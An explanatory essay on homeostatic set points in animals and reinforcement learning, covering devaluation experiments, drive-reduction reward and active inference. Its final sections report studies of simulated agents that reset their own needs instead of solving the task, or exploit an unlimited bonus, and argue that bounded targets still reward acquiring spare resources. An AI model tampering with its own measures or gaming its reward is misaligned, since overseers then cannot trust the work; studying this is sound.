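Some set points change with the body's circumstances. In a fever, for example, the set point for body temperature rises, so a person at 37 °C whose set point has moved to 39 °C shivers. Someone with heatstroke, by contrast, may be at 39 °C or more with a normal set point.

Allostasis is regulation that changes in anticipation of a need. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as measuring need against a set point that is itself controlled. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses the word more narrowly, for a theory in which cues trigger protective reflexes.

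Their main example of anticipation is an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. On the first day the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue appeared without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The animals had evidently learned to start warming themselves when the cue appeared.

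This could be a higher set point or a correction added to a fixed one, and the two can be hard to distinguish. Suppose the heating controller that adds 9 degrees' worth of heat for each degree below its set point learns that someone is about to open a window, which would cool the room by 5 degrees. It can add 5 degrees' worth of heat directly, or it can raise its set point by 5/9 of a degree. Both methods keep the room at 18 °C if the window opens, and both make it half a degree too warm if the window stays shut. With integral action the two methods would give different results, because a controller with a raised set point would eventually bring the room to that set point.

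An agent can also act in anticipation without making a forecast. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could respond to the cue by warming itself or by doing nothing. It learned a value for each response from the changes in its deviation from the set point over the next 24 hours, and came to prefer warming itself. Stored values were enough because the cue always meant the same thing and the set point never changed.

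### Why changing targets favour a model

Suppose a room is at 16 °C with 70 per cent humidity, and the controller can take one of three actions. The penalties are squared deviations from the target.

| Action | Next temperature | Next humidity | Penalty, target 18 °C | Penalty, target 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light the stove | 18 °C | 65% | 0 | 25 |
| Open the window | 13 °C | 60% | 25 | 0 |
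| Boil a kettle | 16.5 °C | 78% | 2.25 | 324 |

A model-free learner trained only on the first target stores the penalties 0, 25 and 2.25. When the target becomes 60 per cent humidity, the stove still has the lowest stored penalty, and the learner cannot tell from these numbers that the window would be better. A controller that has learned the next temperature and humidity for each action can work out the penalties for either target, or for both at once. To do this, it must have tracked humidity before humidity was part of the target.

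Changing set points are a better argument for models than long horizons are. A longer horizon makes stored penalties harder to learn, but the controller has to learn them only once, whereas it may have to relearn them each time a set point changes. For example, if relearning adds 20 to the total penalty after every change, and learning a model adds 100 once, using the model gives a lower total penalty from the sixth change onwards.

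But a controller can handle many changes of target without a model. An ordinary thermostat works at any setting on its dial because its rule depends only on how far the temperature is from that setting. In the two-level heating system, the water's target may change every few minutes, and the lower loop follows it with the same rule. The argument for a model applies when a new target calls for a different kind of action, such as when the target changes from warmth to dryness.

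A compromise between storing penalties and storing a model is to store a separate value for each type of reward. *Reward Bases* proposes that the brain does this and weights the values by current need. When an animal has eaten its fill of one food, the weight for that food falls, which makes anything that predicts the food less appealing without any new learning.

A controller that has stored the average of the controlled variable x and the average of x² for each action can calculate the expected squared deviation from any set point r, because (x − r)² equals x² − 2rx + r². If an action leads equally often to 16 and 20 °C, the two averages are 18 and 328. The expected squared deviation is then 4 for a set point of 18 °C and 8 for a set point of 20 °C.

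The shortcut is less reliable over several steps because the stored averages are based on the controller's past behavior, which may change with a new set point. The shortcut also covers only the quantities the controller has been tracking. As the range of goals grows, such shortcuts have to contain more information about the environment, which fits what Richens and colleagues proved about agents that succeed at many goals.

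### Rewards that lose their value

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether animals work from stored values. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, with the lever absent, the experimenters make the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or giving it a drug that makes it ill after eating. When the rat gets the lever back, no food arrives, so it can't learn from the taste that pressing is no longer worthwhile. If it presses less anyway, it has presumably combined two separate facts, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. If it presses as much as before, it may be following a habit, a response that a situation triggers regardless of the result.

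Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals made of light and sound. During one signal only the first lever earned sucrose pellets, and during the other only the second did. After six training sessions, the rats ate pellets freely on three days. Half the rats then received lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and the other half received a harmless salt injection. In a test without pellets, the two groups pressed about equally, and both favoured the correct lever for each signal. When pellets became available again, the rats that had been made ill pressed less than the others.

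A second experiment, with 23 rats, made one signal less reliable. In the last three training sessions, the rats could earn pellets during only half of its appearances. In the test, the previously ill rats pressed less than the others during the unreliable signal, but not during the reliable one. The same animals seem to have used a stored rule in a stable situation and considered the outcome in a less predictable one. Turner and Balleine caution that ignoring devaluation doesn't prove a habit, since a confused animal would do the same. But confusion poorly explains their first experiment, because the rats chose the correct lever.

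Long practice doesn't always produce habits. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* tested rats after at least 100 sessions of pressing a lever for alcohol. The rats still pressed the lever less right after having alcohol than right after having sucrose, although individual rats varied.

The evidence for trained habits in people is weaker. One earlier experiment found that people who had trained for three days kept pressing for a food after eating their fill of it, while those who had trained for one day cut back. Three later studies failed to replicate this difference. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) replaced the food with money and devalued one outcome by making it a loss. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three, and the extra training had no effect on habit-like pressing. Most students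 adjusted to the change, and those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that many apparent habits in the earlier studies came from people who still wanted the food.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports a similar result from three experiments that changed the effect of an action instead of the value of its outcome. When an action stopped bringing extra rewards, people with three days of practice cut back on it as much as people with less practice did. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found that repetition didn't make responses more habitual, although people said their responses felt more automatic.

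Sensitivity to devaluation supports the changing-target argument but requires only a simple model. A rat can pass a devaluation test if it knows which food a lever brings and whether it currently likes that food.

### When a repellent cue becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed the animals' need instead of the value of their food. Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, they would get a squirt of salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, straight into their mouths whatever they did. A second lever signalled a sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

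Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of a sodium shortage, which they had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any solution. When the salt lever first came out, the rats approached it within seconds, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

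A measure of salt appetite confirmed that the drugs had worked. The rats drank about 21 millilitres of a milder salt solution, compared with about 3 millilitres normally. Five days after the first test, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were tested again and were less attracted to the salt lever, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that stored values can't explain this. The lever had only ever preceded something disgusting, so its stored value should still have been negative when it reappeared. The rats must have learned that it signalled salt in particular, and their new need then made salt attractive. They learned the link between lever and salt, but presumably inherited the response to a sodium shortage, since they had never experienced one before.

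*Reward Bases* suggests a rival explanation, in which the rats store a separate value for salt and the shortage changes that value's weight from negative to positive. But the two explanations are more similar than they seem, because a rat that attaches a separate value for salt to one lever has already learned that this lever predicts salt.

The experiment is good evidence that the rats made a prediction about the world, but not that they knew what their actions would do. Pressing the lever had never produced salt, and the lever wasn't salty. In Pearl's terms, the rats needed only an association between lever and salt. Approaching a cue for salt may often lead an animal to it in the wild. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of elephants in Kenya that follow volcanic smoke to a mountain where they have previously found salty rocks.

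The evidence about actions is mixed. According to Robinson and Berridge, other salt-deprived rats did not take actions that would bring salt until they had tasted it again while deprived. But they also cite an experiment in which a shortage directly increased pressing on a lever associated with salt. Animals may be able to revalue a cue immediately and still need experience to revalue some actions.

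Dayan and Berridge offer another explanation of why some responses survive devaluation. With long training, an animal's prediction might become less specific, changing from a particular food to "something tasty". Making the animal dislike that food would then have little effect on its response, even though it was still predicting an outcome. So an animal that ignores devaluation could still have a model, but a vague one.

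### Reward as a fall in deviation

Reinforcement learning usually treats reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin define it in terms of set points. They call the distance between the body's internal state and its set points "drive", D, and define the reward for a step as the fall in drive:

r(t) = D(t) − D(t + 1)

Suppose an animal is 6 units of water below its set point, each drink provides 4 units, and D is the square of the deviation. The first drink lowers D from 36 to 4, so its reward is 32. The second takes the animal from 2 units below the set point to 2 units above it, so its reward is 0. The third takes it to 6 units above, so its reward is −32.

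Let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight. The discounted sum of rewards is

[D(0) − D(1)] + γ[D(1) − D(2)] + γ²[D(2) − D(3)] + …

D(1) appears twice, once with a weight of −1 and once with a weight of γ, so its total weight is −(1 − γ). The total weight of D(2) is −γ(1 − γ), and so on. As long as D stays within limits, the sum therefore equals

D(0) − (1 − γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …]

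The controller can't change D(0), so it gets the most reward by minimising the discounted sum of later deviations. Maximising this kind of reward is the same task as staying near the set points.

In the clogged pellet stove example, if D is the plain deviation, doing nothing leaves D at 2 degrees and earns no reward. Cleaning raises D to 3 and then lowers it to 0, so the rewards are −1 and 3. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. The formula gives the same answer, 2 − 0.1 × 3. Cleaning is better than doing nothing whenever γ is above one third.

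Without discounting, the rewards over T steps sum to D(0) − D(T), which depends only on the deviations at the start and end. A controller that cleaned the stove after a hundred cold hours would get the same total as one that cleaned it at once. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, but this follows from their choice to reward reductions in deviation. A controller penalized by D at every step would have a reason to clean early even without discounting.

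Keramati and Gutkin cite the good regulator theorem as a reason why an animal must learn a model of its environment, "either explicit or implicit". But their equivalence between seeking reward and physiological stability doesn't require a model, because it concerns what the animal should achieve, not how. They illustrate their theory with a model-free learner.

*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) applies set points to the learner itself. Its agent's internal state includes a measure of "stress", and the agent's deficit is half the squared distance between that state and a preferred one. When stress is too high, the agent raises its learning rate, which is meant to correct the behaviour that caused the stress.

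### Whether a set point is a prediction

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, describes a set point as an observation that the system expects. The system acts to minimise surprise, defined as −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability it assigns to observing x. If a heating controller expects temperatures in a bell curve centred on r with standard deviation σ, its surprise at a temperature x is

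(x − r)²/(2σ²) + a constant

For a given σ, minimising surprise is therefore the same as minimising squared deviation from r. A smaller σ gives the same deviation more weight. At 16 °C, with an expected temperature of 18 °C, the first term is 2 if σ is 1 degree and 8 if σ is half a degree. Keramati and Gutkin note that their drive can be interpreted in the same way. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* likewise treats learning and choosing actions as two ways of minimising surprise.

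Critics object to calling r a prediction. Someone who predicts 18 °C every night but finds 16 °C should start to predict 16 °C, but a thermostat shouldn't lower its set point for that reason. If a "prediction" doesn't change in response to evidence, they say, it would be clearer to call it a set point.

Defenders can reply that one quantity then covers both perception and action, since a system can reduce surprise by revising its beliefs or by changing the world. The expectation is also accurate in a sense, because living people nearly always have a body temperature close to 37 °C.

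The critics are right that a controller that makes forecasts has to store its target separately. A hiker caught in a snowstorm may correctly predict that their temperature will fall to 35 °C and still try to keep it at 37 °C. If a single number served as both forecast and target, accepting the forecast would remove the reason to seek shelter. Active inference can represent this case by keeping expected and preferred observations separate, and the dispute is then mostly about words. Calling a set point a prediction doesn't give a thermostat a forward model, because a set point of 18 °C contains no information about what the furnace does.

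### Targets that can be met

A controller at its set point has nothing more to gain at that moment, while a system that gets 1 point per unit of heat it produces can always gain by producing more. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives two forms of the homeostatic objective, one that penalises departures from the set point in either direction and one that penalises departures on only one side. The first penalises a surplus of water and the second may not, but neither rewards an unlimited surplus.

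However, a controller with a modest target may benefit from more resources, because it has to keep meeting the target. Suppose a furnace has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in any winter, and a failure would add 1,000 to the total squared deviation. If failures are independent, the expected penalty is 100 with no spare furnace, 10 with one and 1 with two. The first spare therefore reduces the expected penalty by 90, the second by 9 and the third by 0.9. If getting each spare adds a penalty of 5, the controller should get two and stop. If spares add no penalty, it always benefits slightly from another. Counting deviations over a hundred winters would make each spare a hundred times as valuable, if it lasted that long.

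The value of knowledge follows a similar pattern, because a better forecast can at most remove the penalty that remains. But a controller whose next target is uncertain has a reason to learn things that its present target doesn't require. For example, the rats' knowledge of which lever was associated with salt became more useful when their need changed.

A bounded target therefore removes the reward for exceeding it, but doesn't by itself limit how much effort the controller puts into making sure it meets the target. A penalty on effort can limit that effort, as in the furnace example. So can a standard the controller can fully satisfy, such as no more than one failure in 50 winters, which a single spare achieves.

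Designers can also use a range instead of a single set point. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes preferred ranges for an artificial agent's energy, temperature and mechanical strain, with a penalty for leaving them. It suggests that this may stop success at a task from compensating for serious internal damage. This can fail if the agent adds the task reward and the penalty with fixed weights and the reward is unlimited, because enough reward outweighs any finite penalty.

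### An agent that can reset its own needs

A controller can also meet its target by interfering with its measurements, as when someone warms a thermostat's sensor instead of the room. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether limiting the available reward prevents this. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated grid. They had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and in most versions grew over time. D was the sum of the squared needs, which started at 0.75, and the agents received any fall in D as extra reward. The formula above limited this extra reward to 0.75 in total, whatever the agents did. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 additional point.

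Some agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero. Using a standard model-free learning method, only 2 of 80 agents with this action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, none of the 20 agents with the action learned, and all 20 without it did. The agents that failed kept their needs low but otherwise chose their actions almost at random. They usually picked up the key, but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of attempts.

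Their objective didn't favour this behaviour. An attempt that doesn't reach the goal can never earn more than 0.75, and on all 200 layouts tested for the first task, Metoyer found routes worth at least 1.46 that used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal. The problem was therefore in how the agents learned. One possible reason is that an agent with no needs left gets no extra reward for picking up the key or opening the door, so it loses the signals that would have led it towards the goal. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one direct comparison 11 of 20 agents with no extra reward learned the task, compared with 1 of 20 that could reset their needs.

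A small penalty for each reset solved the problem. All 20 agents learned the task when the penalty was 0.1 points, compared with 3 when it was 0.01.

In another comparison, limiting the reward made agents less likely to exploit it but did not reliably stop them. Metoyer gave some agents a fixed bonus for every pick-up or change to the door, with no limit on the total. All 20 exploited the bonus by picking up objects about 297 times per attempt. Under the same training settings, none of the agents with needs, whose reward was limited, did this. Under other settings, where needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 agents with needs repeatedly dropped and picked up the key.

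Changing needs also gave no advantage in learning. Without the reset action, agents whose needs refilled took a median of about 312,000 steps to first solve the task, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs never refilled. The benefit seems to have come from the rewards for reaching intermediate steps, which Metoyer chose by hand.

Metoyer also calculated the best policy for a smaller grid, using a complete model of that grid. The policy used the reset once or twice, depending on how fast the needs grew, and reached the goal in 12 or 13 steps. This suggests that knowing the consequences of a reset could help an agent avoid the trap. It isn't a fair comparison of learning methods, though, because the calculation started with the correct model and used information about the whole grid, while the learning agents saw only part of theirs.
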